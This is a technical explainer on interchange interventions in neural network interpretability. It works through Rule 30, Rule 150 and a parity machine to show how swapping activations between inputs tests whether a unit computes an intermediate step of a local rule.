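# Interchange interventions for testing whether a network component computes a step of a local rule

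## Local rules, windows and the question a swap answers

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about what a part of a trained neural network computes. The experimenter runs the network on one input, records the numbers that the part produces, and substitutes them for the numbers in the same place while the network runs on another input. The hypothesis predicts the resulting output, and the prediction may turn out false. Researchers first used the method on language models, where hypotheses are rough and nobody can list all the inputs. The method is easier to follow, and its results are easier to judge, when the hypothesis concerns a local rule.

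A local rule is a fixed function that gives the next value of a cell, or the next state of a machine, from a small set of current values. The cells used to compute one output are the rule's window. The best-known local rules belong to cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In Conway's Game of Life, the window is a cell and its eight neighbours. Any such rule can be written as a table. With M possible values per cell and D cells in the window, the table has M^D rows and can be filled in M^(M^D) ways (Gilpin, 2020, *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*). The table for the Game of Life has 512 rows. For a row of binary cells in which each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours, the table has only eight rows, so there are 256 possible rules.

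### Rule 30

One of those 256 is Rule 30, which Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*. Write L, C and R for the left, centre and right cells of the window. The whole rule is then:

| L C R | C OR R | next value of the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
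| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column, read from bottom to top, is 00011110, which is 30 in binary. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, Wolfram gives this as the reason for the rule's name. When the rule runs for many steps from a single black cell, it produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three basic questions about its centre column. Any single step can still be looked up in the table.

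A formula gives the same eight answers: next value = L XOR (C OR R). OR yields 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR yields 1 when exactly one of them is. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) states the rule in words that closely follow the formula, with black for 1 and white for 0. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. Someone who applies the rule this way first works out C OR R and then uses the result to decide whether to copy L or flip it. That result, m, is an intermediate value, meaning that the computation produces it on the way to its output.

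The table can be reproduced without computing m, however. For binary cells, C OR R equals C + R + CR modulo 2, so the next value equals L + C + R + CR modulo 2. Wolfram rearranges this arithmetic to run the rule sideways, recovering L from the other two cells and the output. A person working from the sum could add L to C, then add R, then the product, and never compute C OR R. The claim that a network computes C OR R and then flips L if the result is 1 is therefore considerably stronger than the claim that it computes Rule 30, and interchange interventions are for testing the stronger kind of claim.

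The same distinction arises for finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed set of states and reads symbols one at a time. Its transition function gives the next state from the current state and symbol. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has read an odd number of 1s is in state 0 for even and 1 for odd, and its rule is next state = state XOR symbol. The window holds two values, the state and the symbol, and the table has four rows. With s states and k symbols, the table would have s × k rows. A cellular automaton takes its window from neighbouring cells at one moment, whereas a machine takes its window from its current state and the incoming symbol. For testing, I think they can be treated as the same kind of object.

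### What there is inside a network

A neural network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, for example replacing anything negative with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The list of activations in one layer is called an activation vector.

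How a window enters these vectors depends on the network's design. In the networks that Gilpin trained on two-dimensional automata, the first layer takes in a cell and its eight neighbours, and later layers use only the numbers already computed for that cell, so the whole window enters at the start. A recurrent network updates a single activation vector each time a symbol arrives, so that vector is the natural place to look for a machine's state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate activation vector for every input position at every layer, and components called attention heads move information between positions. The unit in an interchange intervention is the part the experimenter chooses to test, which can be a neuron, a group of neurons, a whole vector, an attention head's output, or a direction in a vector (a fixed weighted combination of its numbers).

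### Why correct outputs are not enough

Two very small networks for Rule 30 illustrate the problem. Both use neurons that output 1 when the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise.

We can call the first the OR network. One of its neurons outputs 1 when C + R is at least 1, so its activation is m, and another passes L along. In the next layer, one neuron is active when L is 1 and m is 0, and another when L is 0 and m is 1. The output is 1 if either is active, which is L XOR m.

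The second is a lookup network. Its middle layer has eight neurons, one for each row of the table, and each is active only on its own row. The output neuron is 1 when the neuron for 001, 010, 011 or 100 is active. No neuron in this network holds the value of C OR R.

Both networks get all eight rows right, and since there are only eight inputs, no further test of their outputs can tell them apart. The usual test on held-out examples does little to help because, as Gilpin points out, an arbitrary rule can map any window to any value, so a network cannot infer a held-out row from the others. A perfect score therefore shows that the network has learned every row, but not how it computes them.

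Gilpin also shows that a network can compute any cellular automaton in at least two ways. One hand-built construction matches each possible window against a template, much as the lookup network does, and another narrows down the answer layer by layer, like a search through a tree. He then trained large networks, each with twelve hidden layers of 100 neurons, on 2,560 sampled rules. All reached perfect accuracy, but simpler rules tended to produce layers with specialised roles, while more complex rules produced shallower arrangements. Repeated training on the same rule gave very similar networks, at least when the networks were wide, so training seems to favour some solutions, though accuracy doesn't reveal which. His measure, based on the statistics of activation patterns, can tell a layered arrangement from a shallow one, but it does not identify a quantity such as C OR R.

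Reading the weights is enough to understand the OR network, because somebody chose them with the formula in mind. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) build a similar network by hand that decides whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation (both equal or both unequal). When they instead train a network on this task, they report that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it follows the same steps.

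### Probes and deletions

A more direct approach is to train a probe, a small classifier, to read m from the activations. A probe can find m in the OR network, but it can also find m in the lookup network. C OR R is 0 only on rows 000 and 100, so a probe can add the activations of the neurons for those two rows, subtract the sum from 1, and get m right every time, although nothing later in the network computes that sum. A probe would even succeed on the raw input, where it need only check whether C + R is at least 1. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it.

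Deletion, or ablation, tests whether a network uses a unit. The experimenter replaces the unit's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or noise, and checks how the output changes. Setting the neuron for m in the OR network to zero makes the output a copy of L, which is wrong on six of the eight rows, so the network clearly uses that neuron. Suppose the network also has a neuron k that is always 1, and the neuron for m now fires when C + R + 2k is at least 3. This doesn't change the network's normal outputs. But if k is set to zero, the sum can't reach 3, so m stays at 0 and the same six rows go wrong in the same way, even though k carries no information about the cells. *Causal Abstraction* makes the general point that ablation studies try to establish whether a model uses a concept and do not characterise how.

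A probe shows what a unit contains and a deletion shows that the output depends on the unit, but together they do not show that the network computes a step of the rule. In the lookup network, a probe reads m perfectly from the middle layer, and zeroing that layer leaves the output stuck at 0, which is wrong on four rows. Yet the network does not compute C OR R and then flip L when the result is 1.

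An interchange intervention, or swap, tests both whether a unit carries a given quantity and whether the rest of the network uses that quantity as the rule says. The experimenter runs the network on one input (the base input), replaces the unit's activation with the one it takes on a second input (the source input), and compares the output with the rule's prediction. The constant neuron k fails this test because its activation is the same on every input, so swapping it never changes the output. If k carried m, the output would have to change whenever the swap changed m.

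### Where the method came from

The term "interchange intervention" and its definition come from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Dancing entails moving, but "not" reverses the direction, so not moving entails not dancing. Their hypothesized algorithm finds the relation between the two words, then reverses it if "not" is present. Its structure is very close to that of Rule 30, with the word relation as m and the presence of "not" as L.

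Geiger and colleagues applied output tests, probes and swaps to BERT, a transformer language model, so their paper is a useful comparison of the three methods. The output tests alone refuted the hypothesis for a version with ordinary training. It scored 94.4% on examples without "not" and 2.2% on examples with it, so it was evidently ignoring the word. After further training on negated sentences, it reached 90% on negated sentences whose key words had not appeared in that training, though they considered this weak evidence about the model's internal structure. Probes then found the word relation in 34 of the 36 activation vectors examined. This is compatible with the hypothesis but does little to show where the model stores the relation or whether it uses it.

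The researchers chose one of the 36 vectors for the swaps, after a random sample suggested it was the most promising, and tried every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million pairs. They found four groups of examples, of 98, 63, 47 and 37, within which every swap gave the output that the algorithm predicted. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups larger than 20 would have been below one in a hundred million, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result. Still, the largest group covers less than 4% of the examples. Larger groups may exist, since the search was greedy and covered only one vector in full, but the result supports little more than the "partially" in the title. The paper describes the method as "not yet formally grounded".

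*Causal Abstraction* supplies much of that grounding, including a definition of interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which network and hypothesis agree. Many researchers call an interchange intervention "activation patching", but others also use that term for deletions or arbitrary changes to a vector. Geiger and colleagues propose to use "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden vectors and "interchange intervention" only when the new value is the one the unit takes on another input. The narrower term is the useful one for a local rule. Adding an arbitrary vector to a layer may change the output, but Rule 30 doesn't determine what that change should be.

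## How one swap is carried out and what the rule predicts

### The hypothesis as a causal model

To work out what Rule 30 predicts for a swap, an experimenter has to write the hypothesis in a form that allows the same swap. A causal model is such a form. It consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from others. Here the variables are the cells L, C and R, the intermediate value m and the output y. The input fixes the cells, and two functions give the rest:

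m = C OR R

y = L XOR m

Intervening on the model means overriding one of these functions with a fixed value. Suppose somebody sets m to 0. The first function drops out, C and R have no further influence, and y is L XOR 0, which is just L. If somebody sets m to 1, y is the opposite of L. In a swap, the fixed value comes from the source input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, write the calculation out for a model with a single intermediate variable: compute the variable on the source, then compute the output from the base input and that value. For Rule 30 this gives

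y after the swap = L(base) XOR m(source).

The prediction depends on the causal model as well as on Rule 30's table. Another model could use p = L XOR C as the intermediate value, with y = p XOR (R AND NOT C), and still get all eight rows right. But with 000 as the base and 100 as the source, swapping m should give 0 XOR 0 = 0, while swapping p should give 1 XOR 0 = 1. People who disagree about whether a neuron carries m or p will therefore expect different results from this swap, even though they agree about every ordinary input.

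The experimenter also has to specify which unit of the network stands for m, a choice called the alignment. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as assigning separate groups of neurons to the variables (some neurons may be left over) and translating each group's activations into values of its variable. The output needs a translation too, since a trained network might produce 0.93 where the rule has 1. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, include a fixed output map for this purpose, such as picking the most probable answer. For a binary cell, rounding the output to 0 or 1 would be enough.

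### The procedure

With the causal model and the alignment in place, one swap goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the source input and save the unit's activation.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the unit with the saved activation. Let all later layers compute from the altered state.
3. Read the output and translate it into a cell value.
4. Compute m from the source in the causal model, put it in place of the base's m, and compute y.
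5. Compare the two outputs.

The network needs no retraining. Apart from the choice of unit, the first three steps don't depend on the hypothesis, so the comparison in the last step is a real test in which the network's output can differ from the rule's prediction.

### A worked example

A small network makes it possible to follow every number. Its neurons use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The first layer passes L along and computes

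h1 = ReLU(C + R)

h2 = ReLU(C + R − 1)

The next layer again passes L along and has a neuron for m = h1 − h2. The output is

y = L + m − 2 ReLU(L + m − 1)

The sum C + R is 0, 1 or 2. Since h2 is 1 only when both cells are 1, subtracting it changes the 2 to a 1 and leaves the other sums unchanged, so m equals C OR R. In the last line, L + m already equals L XOR m unless both are 1, in which case the ReLU term subtracts 2 to give 0.

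Now take 001 as the base and 100 as the source, and let the unit be the neuron for m.

| | source 100 | base 001 | base 001 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 = ReLU(C + R) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 = ReLU(C + R − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m | 0 | 1 | 0, copied from the source |
| L + m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(L + m − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The causal model predicts L(base) XOR m(source) = 0 XOR 0 = 0, and the network gives 0. Note that h1 and h2 keep their base values in the last column. They still add up to m = 1, but the overwritten neuron no longer reflects them. (Swapping only h1 would be a different experiment, with a less tidy result.)

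This pair is useful because both windows normally give 1, so the 0 can't come from a swap that had no effect or from one that simply carried the source's answer over to the base run. Geiger and colleagues use a pair with the same property for their hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes. In the base, only the first two shapes match, and in the source only the last two do, so both outputs are False. Copying the four neurons that represent "the last two match" from source to base changes the answer to True, as the causal model predicts.

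Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe the same kind of swap for the carry digit in two-digit addition. The base is 27 + 64 = 91, which carries a 1, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which carries nothing. If a language model holds the carry in some unit and uses it in the standard way, replacing that unit's value in the base with its value from the source should give 81, rather than 91 or 29.

We can also try the 001/100 pair on the lookup network from the previous section, which has one neuron for each row of the table. If the unit is the whole middle layer, the swap activates the neuron for 100 instead of the one for 001, and the output is still 1. If the unit is only the two neurons for 000 and 100, from which a probe could read m perfectly, the swap activates the neuron for 100 while the one for 001 stays active, and the output is again 1. The rule predicts 0 in both cases, so neither choice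 of unit passes.

### Exact causal abstraction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues define causal abstraction by requiring agreement on every choice of base and source, so one successful swap is not enough to establish it. Rule 30 has eight windows, which give 8 × 8 = 64 ordered pairs of base and source. The causal model is an exact causal abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if the network's output after the swap equals L(base) XOR m(source) for all 64 pairs. The order matters because the prediction is 1 with base 000 and source 001, but 0 with the two exchanged.

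In the hand-built network, the output after the swap depends only on the base's L and the source's m, so only four cases need checking instead of 64 calculations.

| L of base | m of source | number of pairs | L + m | network's output | L XOR m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The output matches the prediction for all 64 pairs. In the lookup network, by contrast, swapping the whole middle layer always produces the source's normal output, which matches the prediction only for the 32 pairs where base and source have the same L.

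A network can get every ordinary input right and still fail this test by a small margin. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example that computes A AND B from two inner activations, u = 0.45A + 0.05B and v = 0.05A + 0.5B. It answers "true" when u + v exceeds 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that u stands for A and v for B. Take A = 0, B = 1 as the base and A = 1, B = 0 as the source, and replace the base's u with the source's. The causal model now has A = 1 and B = 1, so it predicts "true". The network has u = 0.45 and v = 0.5, so u + v = 0.95 and it answers "false". Of the 32 possible swaps (16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables), six fail. After a single training step on one swap, which moved the main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55, all 32 agreed.

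No input to that network produces u = 0.45 together with v = 0.5, so the swap created a new state, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues point out for their own example. By the definition, such a failure counts in full against the hypothesis. But someone could reasonably reply that the network never has to handle this state, and that its behaviour there is little evidence of how it handles real inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, lists unnatural hidden states among the main risks of the method. The hand-built Rule 30 network avoids the problem because each of the four combinations of L and m occurs on some window, which is not guaranteed in a trained network. After the 001/100 swap, for instance, the hand-built network's second layer is in exactly the state that 000 produces.

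Swaps test a version of the definition that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls "input-restricted", because every inserted value is one that some input produces. A stricter version also allows values that no input produces. In the hand-built network, suppose the alignment counts any activation of at least 0.5 as m = 1. An activation of 2 then also means m = 1, but with L = 0 the network computes 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, where the rule requires 1. The network therefore fails the stricter test, though it passes the restricted one. Since no window makes this neuron equal 2, the restricted version seems the right one for a claim about how the network processes windows.

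Testing every pair is realistic for local rules and for little else. The Game of Life has 512 windows and so 262,144 ordered pairs, which a computer can get through quickly. The shape network of *Causal Abstraction* has 81 inputs, which makes 6,561 pairs for a swap of one intermediate variable. Swapping both intermediate variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked the whole set by program. For language models, researchers can test only a selection of pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a language model adds, therefore defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset and requires the two outputs to agree on every pair in it. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way of finding the right unit, cautions that high agreement on the tested pairs does not establish exact abstraction. When the dataset is all 64 pairs,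 no pair is left untested, so agreement on every pair does establish it.

### Which parts of the claim the swap tests

Suppose a trained network passes on all 64 pairs. What has the experimenter learned about the unit?

For any one base, the sources 000 and 100 must lead to one output and the other six sources to the opposite one, so the unit's activation must distinguish windows with m = 0 from windows with m = 1. A neuron that merely passes C along can't do this. Its activation is 0 on both 000 and 001, so swapping it in from either source would give the same output. The rule predicts two different outputs, so at least one of the two swaps must fail. Geiger and colleagues make the general point in *Causal Abstraction* that if two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, the alignment doesn't hold. But the activations on the six sources with m = 1 may all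 differ, as long as the later layers treat them alike.

For any one source, the output must depend on the base's L but not on its C or R, even though the network receives all three as input. If another neuron also carried the base's C OR R and influenced the output, some pairs would fail. So passing all 64 pairs shows that the unit carries m, that later layers combine it with L as XOR requires, and that C and R don't reach the output by a route that bypasses the unit, at least in the states tested.

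The swap does not test how the unit came by its value. Suppose we replace h1 and h2 in the hand-built network with three neurons:

d1 = ReLU(R − C)

d2 = ReLU(C − R)

d3 = ReLU(C + R − 1)

and set m = d1 + d2 + d3. For each pair of values of C and R that contains a 1, exactly one of these neurons is active, so m is still C OR R. But the network now gets there by recognising three separate cases, like a small lookup table. Since m has the same value as before on every window, all 64 swaps come out the same. The experiment only ever sees the value that the source run delivers. To find out how the network arrives at that value, an experimenter would need a more detailed causal model, with variables for the steps between the cells and m, and would have to swap those as well. The same goes for the later layers, which might compute XOR by arithmetic or by listing four cases.

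Sutter, Yao and colleagues distinguish a feature's input side, which is how the input sets its value, from its output side, which is how it affects the output. In Rule 30, the input side is m = C OR R and the output side is L XOR m. A swap tests the output side directly, but it checks the input side only as a list of eight values, one for each combination of L, C and R. They conclude that matching the causal model under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a unit to represent the variable faithfully. Their reasons mostly concern how researchers search for the unit.

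Swaps don't test the names of the variables either. A different causal model could use n, which is 1 when C and R are both 0 and is therefore the opposite of m, and set y = 1 when L and n are equal. It makes the same prediction as the original model for each of the 64 pairs, so no swap of this unit can show whether it represents "at least one of C and R is 1" or "neither is", though here the difference is only in labelling. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the usual score more generally for using only the causal model's output after the intervention and ignoring the model's variables, functions and graph.

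### Positions, layers and neighbouring cells

Most of the care goes into specifying exactly what to overwrite. In an example from *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, the base is "The capital of Spain is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". The code replaces numbers 10 to 12 in the output of one block of neurons in layer 0, at the same word position in both sentences.

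The value must be copied into the same layer it came from, because later weights are set for the quantity each neuron normally holds. In the hand-built network, h1 is 2 on the source 011. If this 2 were copied into the neuron for m by mistake, a base with L = 0 would give 0, where the rule predicts 1. That failure would not show whether the network computes C OR R.

Positions matter when a network predicts a whole row at once, because neighbouring windows overlap. The R of one window is the C of the next and the L of the one after that. Suppose the network computes a separate m for every cell, the base row is 00100 and the source row is 10000. We consider the three middle cells, whose windows lie entirely inside the row. At cell 2, the base window is 001 and the source window is 100, the same pair as before.

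| | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| base 00100, normal output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| source 10000, normal output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| base, with m swapped at cell 2 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| base, with m swapped at all three cells | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| base, with the input's third cell changed to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis also predicts that a swap at cell 2 will change only that cell's output, since the other cells' values of m still come from the base. If cell 3 changes as well, the unit probably carries something that several windows share, such as the value of an input cell. Editing the input is no substitute for a swap, which can change one intermediate value by itself. In the last row of the table, changing the third input cell from 1 to 0 sets m to 0 at cell 2, but it also changes the windows of cells 3 and 4.

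For a finite-state machine, the position is a moment in time. In the earlier example, the machine tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The base is 1, 0, 1 and the source begins 1, 1. After two symbols, the base state is 1 and the source state is 0. If an experimenter copies the source's state into the base run at this point, the base's third symbol should produce 0 XOR 1 = 1 instead of the usual 0. It is safest to take the source's activation after the same number of symbols, because the activation may also encode how many symbols the network has read, and a swap between different moments would change that count along with the state.

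### Checking the code

A coding mistake can produce the same results as a false hypothesis, so it's worth running a few swaps whose results are known in advance. The simplest is to swap a unit with itself, using the same input as base and source. The output must not change. If it does, the code may be saving from one place and writing to another, or the network may contain a random element that differs between runs. Geiger and colleagues note that when base and source are always the same, the share of swaps that match the causal model is the network's ordinary accuracy. Eight of the 64 pairs for Rule 30 have the same base and source, so they provide no evidence about m.

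Code that overwrites nothing would also pass this check. The experimenter can catch that error by replacing everything that passes through a layer, using two inputs with different outputs. In the hand-built network, copying both L and m from 001 into a run on 000 must change the output from 0 to 1. The pair 001 and 100 would not catch the error, because both windows give 1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends control swaps on unrelated parts of the network. For a row of cells, one such control is to swap the neuron for m at a distant cell, which should leave the output at cell 2 unchanged whatever the source. If the distant swap changes that output nearly as often as swapping the neuron at cell 2 itself does, the output may be sensitive to disturbance in general, and a change there is weak evidence that the chosen neuron carries m.

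## Pairs of inputs that differ in one window cell

Running all 64 pairs for Rule 30 shows whether a unit passes the test for carrying m = C OR R. But if some pairs fail, the number of failures doesn't show what the unit carries instead, and for a long row of cells nobody can run every pair in every surrounding context. It therefore helps to know which alternative each pair can rule out. This is easiest to work out when base and source differ in only one cell. The unit's activations on the two inputs can then differ only because of that cell, so any effect of the swap is due to it. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) states the general principle that the change in output measures the effect of whatever information in the activation relates to the difference between source and base.

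A window of D binary cells gives D × 2^D ordered pairs of inputs that differ in one cell, or 24 pairs for Rule 30 and 4,608 for the Game of Life.

### When a flip changes the output

In Rule 30 the next value is L XOR (C OR R). Flipping one input of an XOR always flips its result, so flipping L always changes the output. Flipping C changes the output only if it changes C OR R. If R is 1, C OR R is 1 whatever C is, so flipping C has no effect. If R is 0, C OR R equals C, so flipping C flips the output. By the same reasoning, flipping R changes the output only when C is 0.

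These facts apply to ordinary runs. Swapping the unit assigned to m replaces m but leaves the base's L in place, so its predicted effects are different.

| cell that differs | other cells | ordinary outputs of base and source | m in base and source | predicted effect of the swap | ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | any C and R | different | same | none | 8 |
| C | R = 0 | different | different | output flips | 4 |
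| C | R = 1 | same | same | none | 4 |
| R | C = 0 | different | different | output flips | 4 |
| R | C = 1 | same | same | none | 4 |

The hypothesis therefore predicts that the swap will change the base's output in 8 cases and leave it unchanged in 16. The L-only pairs are surprising. For example, with 010 as the base and 110 as the source, the ordinary outputs are 1 and 0, but m is 1 in both, so the swap should leave the base's output at 1.

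### What the predicted changes leave open

With 010 as the base and 000 as the source, the swap lowers m from 1 to 0, and the output should fall from 1 to 0. The network also normally outputs 0 for the source. These two outputs match whenever L is the same in both inputs, because L(base) XOR m(source) then equals L(source) XOR m(source). For all 16 pairs that differ in C or R, swapping a unit that carried the finished answer, or a whole layer that carried all three cells, would therefore give the result predicted for a unit carrying m.

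The L-only pairs rule out both alternatives. A unit that holds the finished answer carries over the source's answer, which is the opposite of the base's, so the output flips on all eight pairs when it should stay the same. The table compares m with several other values a unit might carry, assuming that the rest of the network combines them correctly with the base's other values.

| the unit carries | L differs | C differs, R = 0 | C differs, R = 1 | R differs, C = 0 | R differs, C = 1 |
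|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C OR R | no change | flips | no change | flips | no change |
| nothing that the network uses | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| the finished answer, or the whole window | flips | flips | no change | flips | no change |
| C alone | no change | flips | no change | no change | no change |
| L alone | flips | no change | no change | no change | no change |
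| C XOR R | no change | flips | flips in half the pairs | flips | flips in half the pairs |

The pattern across the columns is much more useful than the total. A unit that the network ignores agrees with the hypothesis on 16 of the 24 pairs, and so does a unit with the finished answer. A unit carrying only C agrees on 20. (How to correct a score for pairs that predict no change is a matter for the section on scoring.)

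The last row needs some explanation. A network could compute C OR R as (C XOR R) OR (C AND R), with one unit for each half. Take 001 as the base and 011 as the source, both of which normally give 1. Swapping in the source's value changes C XOR R from 1 to 0, and the base's C AND R is also 0, so the output becomes 0. If the unit carried m, the output would have stayed at 1. The C XOR R unit fails on only four of the one-cell pairs, and in all four the base and source have the same normal output.

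An experimenter who kept only pairs with different answers would therefore miss it. This selection is common enough that some researchers reserve the word "counterfactual" for inputs with a different answer, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes. The paper itself uses the word for any activation that a component wouldn't naturally take on the given input. Pairs with different answers are a sensible choice for finding out which parts of a network matter at all, but the pairs with equal answers are the ones to keep for deciding between C OR R and C XOR R.

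One-cell pairs are more informative when the changed cell has a second route to the output, as in addition. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, lists several variants of the sum 27 + 64 = 91. In this sum, a unit might carry the 1 from the ones column.

- With 47 + 64 = 111 as the source, only a tens digit differs and the carry is still 1. The swap should leave 91, whereas a unit with the finished answer would give 111. This is the counterpart of an L-only pair.
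- With 24 + 64 = 88 as the source, the carry disappears. The swap should give 81, because the final 1 still comes from the base. A unit with the finished answer would give 88.
- With 21 + 60 = 81 as the source, the carry disappears again and the swap should again give 81, but now this is the source's own answer too.

In the second case, changing a single digit changes the carry and also distinguishes the carry from the answer, because the ones digits directly determine the last digit of the sum as well. In Rule 30, C and R affect the new cell only through C OR R.

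### When C and R are both 1

If C and R are both 1, flipping either of them leaves m at 1. So when the base is 011 or 111, no one-cell source changes m, and the hypothesis always predicts no change. One-cell pairs with these bases therefore can't test the effect of changing m. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) likewise notes that when an OR gate's inputs are mostly 1, generally the only way to affect the output is to set both to 0.

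A network could exploit this gap. Suppose a unit u carries C OR R, but the later layers also receive C AND R by another route and compute

y = L XOR (u OR (C AND R))

The extra term does not change ordinary outputs, because u is already 1 whenever C AND R is. It does not change the results on the 24 one-cell pairs either. But if the base is 011 and the source is 000, the hypothesis predicts 0 and the network gives 1, because the second route keeps the OR at 1. Of the 64 pairs, only the four with 011 or 111 as the base and 000 or 100 as the source fail this way. Finding them requires changing C and R together. The next section chooses pairs by the value of m rather than by a single cell, so it naturally includes such changes.

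### Rule 150 and other XOR rules

The L-only pairs are so useful for Rule 30 that it would be easy to treat them as a general test. They aren't. Rule 150 is the XOR of all three cells:

next value = L XOR C XOR R

Flipping any one cell changes the output. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) uses this property to test learning by withholding one row of the table while training small transformers. Every row that differs from the missing row in one cell has the opposite output, so any method that copies the answer of the most similar rows gets the missing row wrong.

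Because of the same property, the predictions for swaps depend only on which cell differs, not on the values of the others. Suppose a network computes L XOR C first and then XORs the result with R, and we want to know whether a unit carries L alone or L XOR C.

| the unit carries | L differs | C differs | R differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | flips | no change | no change |
| L XOR C | flips | flips | no change |
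| C XOR R | no change | flips | flips |
| L XOR C XOR R | flips | flips | flips |

A C-only pair separates the first two rows, which an L-only pair can't do. With 000 as the base and 010 as the source, a unit carrying L is 0 on both inputs, so the output stays at 0. A unit carrying L XOR C changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. There are seven ways to XOR one or more of the three cells, and each gives a different pattern of output flips across the three single-cell pairs. If the experimenter already knows that the unit carries one of these seven and that the later layers XOR in the remaining cells, three pairs, one for each cell, are enough to identify which one the unit carries.

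The parity machine from earlier sections also follows an XOR rule, but the experimenter can't set its state directly and has to produce it with earlier symbols. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, do this for recurrent networks trained to track the parity of a binary sequence. The network reads one prefix as the base and another as the source. The researchers replace the activations of some units in the base run with those from the source run, then continue the base run on a suffix common to both. The swap succeeds if the final output is the parity of the source prefix followed by the suffix.

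This is also the source's own output, as with the C-only pairs in Rule 30. But here the network hasn't read the suffix when the swap happens, so the units can't already hold the final answer. They could still hold more than parity, such as the last symbol. If two prefixes of equal length differ in one symbol, they have opposite parity, so swapping the units should change the output. Prefixes that differ in two symbols are a useful control because they have the same parity, and the swap should leave the output unchanged.

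### Swapping in both directions

Any two windows give two experiments, since either can be the base, and the results can disagree. Suppose a network contains two copies of m, called u and v, and the next layer computes L XOR (u OR v), but the experimenter has found only u. With 000 as the base and 010 as the source, u changes from 0 to 1 and the output changes to 1, as predicted. With the base and source swapped, u changes from 1 to 0, but v is still 1, so the output stays at 1 when it should fall to 0. Of the eight output changes predicted from the Rule 30 table, only the four in which m should rise from 0 to 1 occur.

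Research on language models calls the two directions "noising" and "denoising" (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Noising inserts an activation from an altered input into a normal run, and a drop in performance suggests that the component is necessary. Denoising inserts an activation from a normal run into a run on the altered input, and a recovery suggests that the component is sufficient. In the example, u is sufficient to turn m on but not necessary to keep it on. A researcher who tried only one direction would either accept u as the sole carrier of m or dismiss it, depending on the direction.

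Duplicates also make an unchanged output harder to interpret. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, no change means that the network encoded the relevant information elsewhere. In the failed direction above, v does encode m elsewhere, but u encodes it too. For the 16 pairs where Rule 30 predicts no change, an unchanged output isn't evidence against the unit.

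### Cells outside the window

In a long row, the window for the output at cell 4 is cells 3, 4 and 5. If base and source differ only at cell 2 or only at cell 6, m at cell 4 is the same in both, so swapping the unit should have no effect.

This control can detect a unit that belongs to a different cell. If the unit actually carries m for cell 5, its value depends on cells 5 and 6. When cell 5 is 0, flipping cell 6 changes the unit, and the swap then changes the output at cell 5. The control can also detect a rule with a wider window than the hypothesis allows. It is most useful for a transformer, which can read from anywhere in the row. A network built to read only three neighbouring cells will pass automatically.

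In language models, a swap usually has at least a small effect somewhere, so the corresponding control must be quantitative. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that swapping activations at selected positions recovered 16% of the difference between two output distributions in one model and 19% in another. These figures are hard to judge on their own. It is more persuasive that the selected positions recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as an equal number of random positions.

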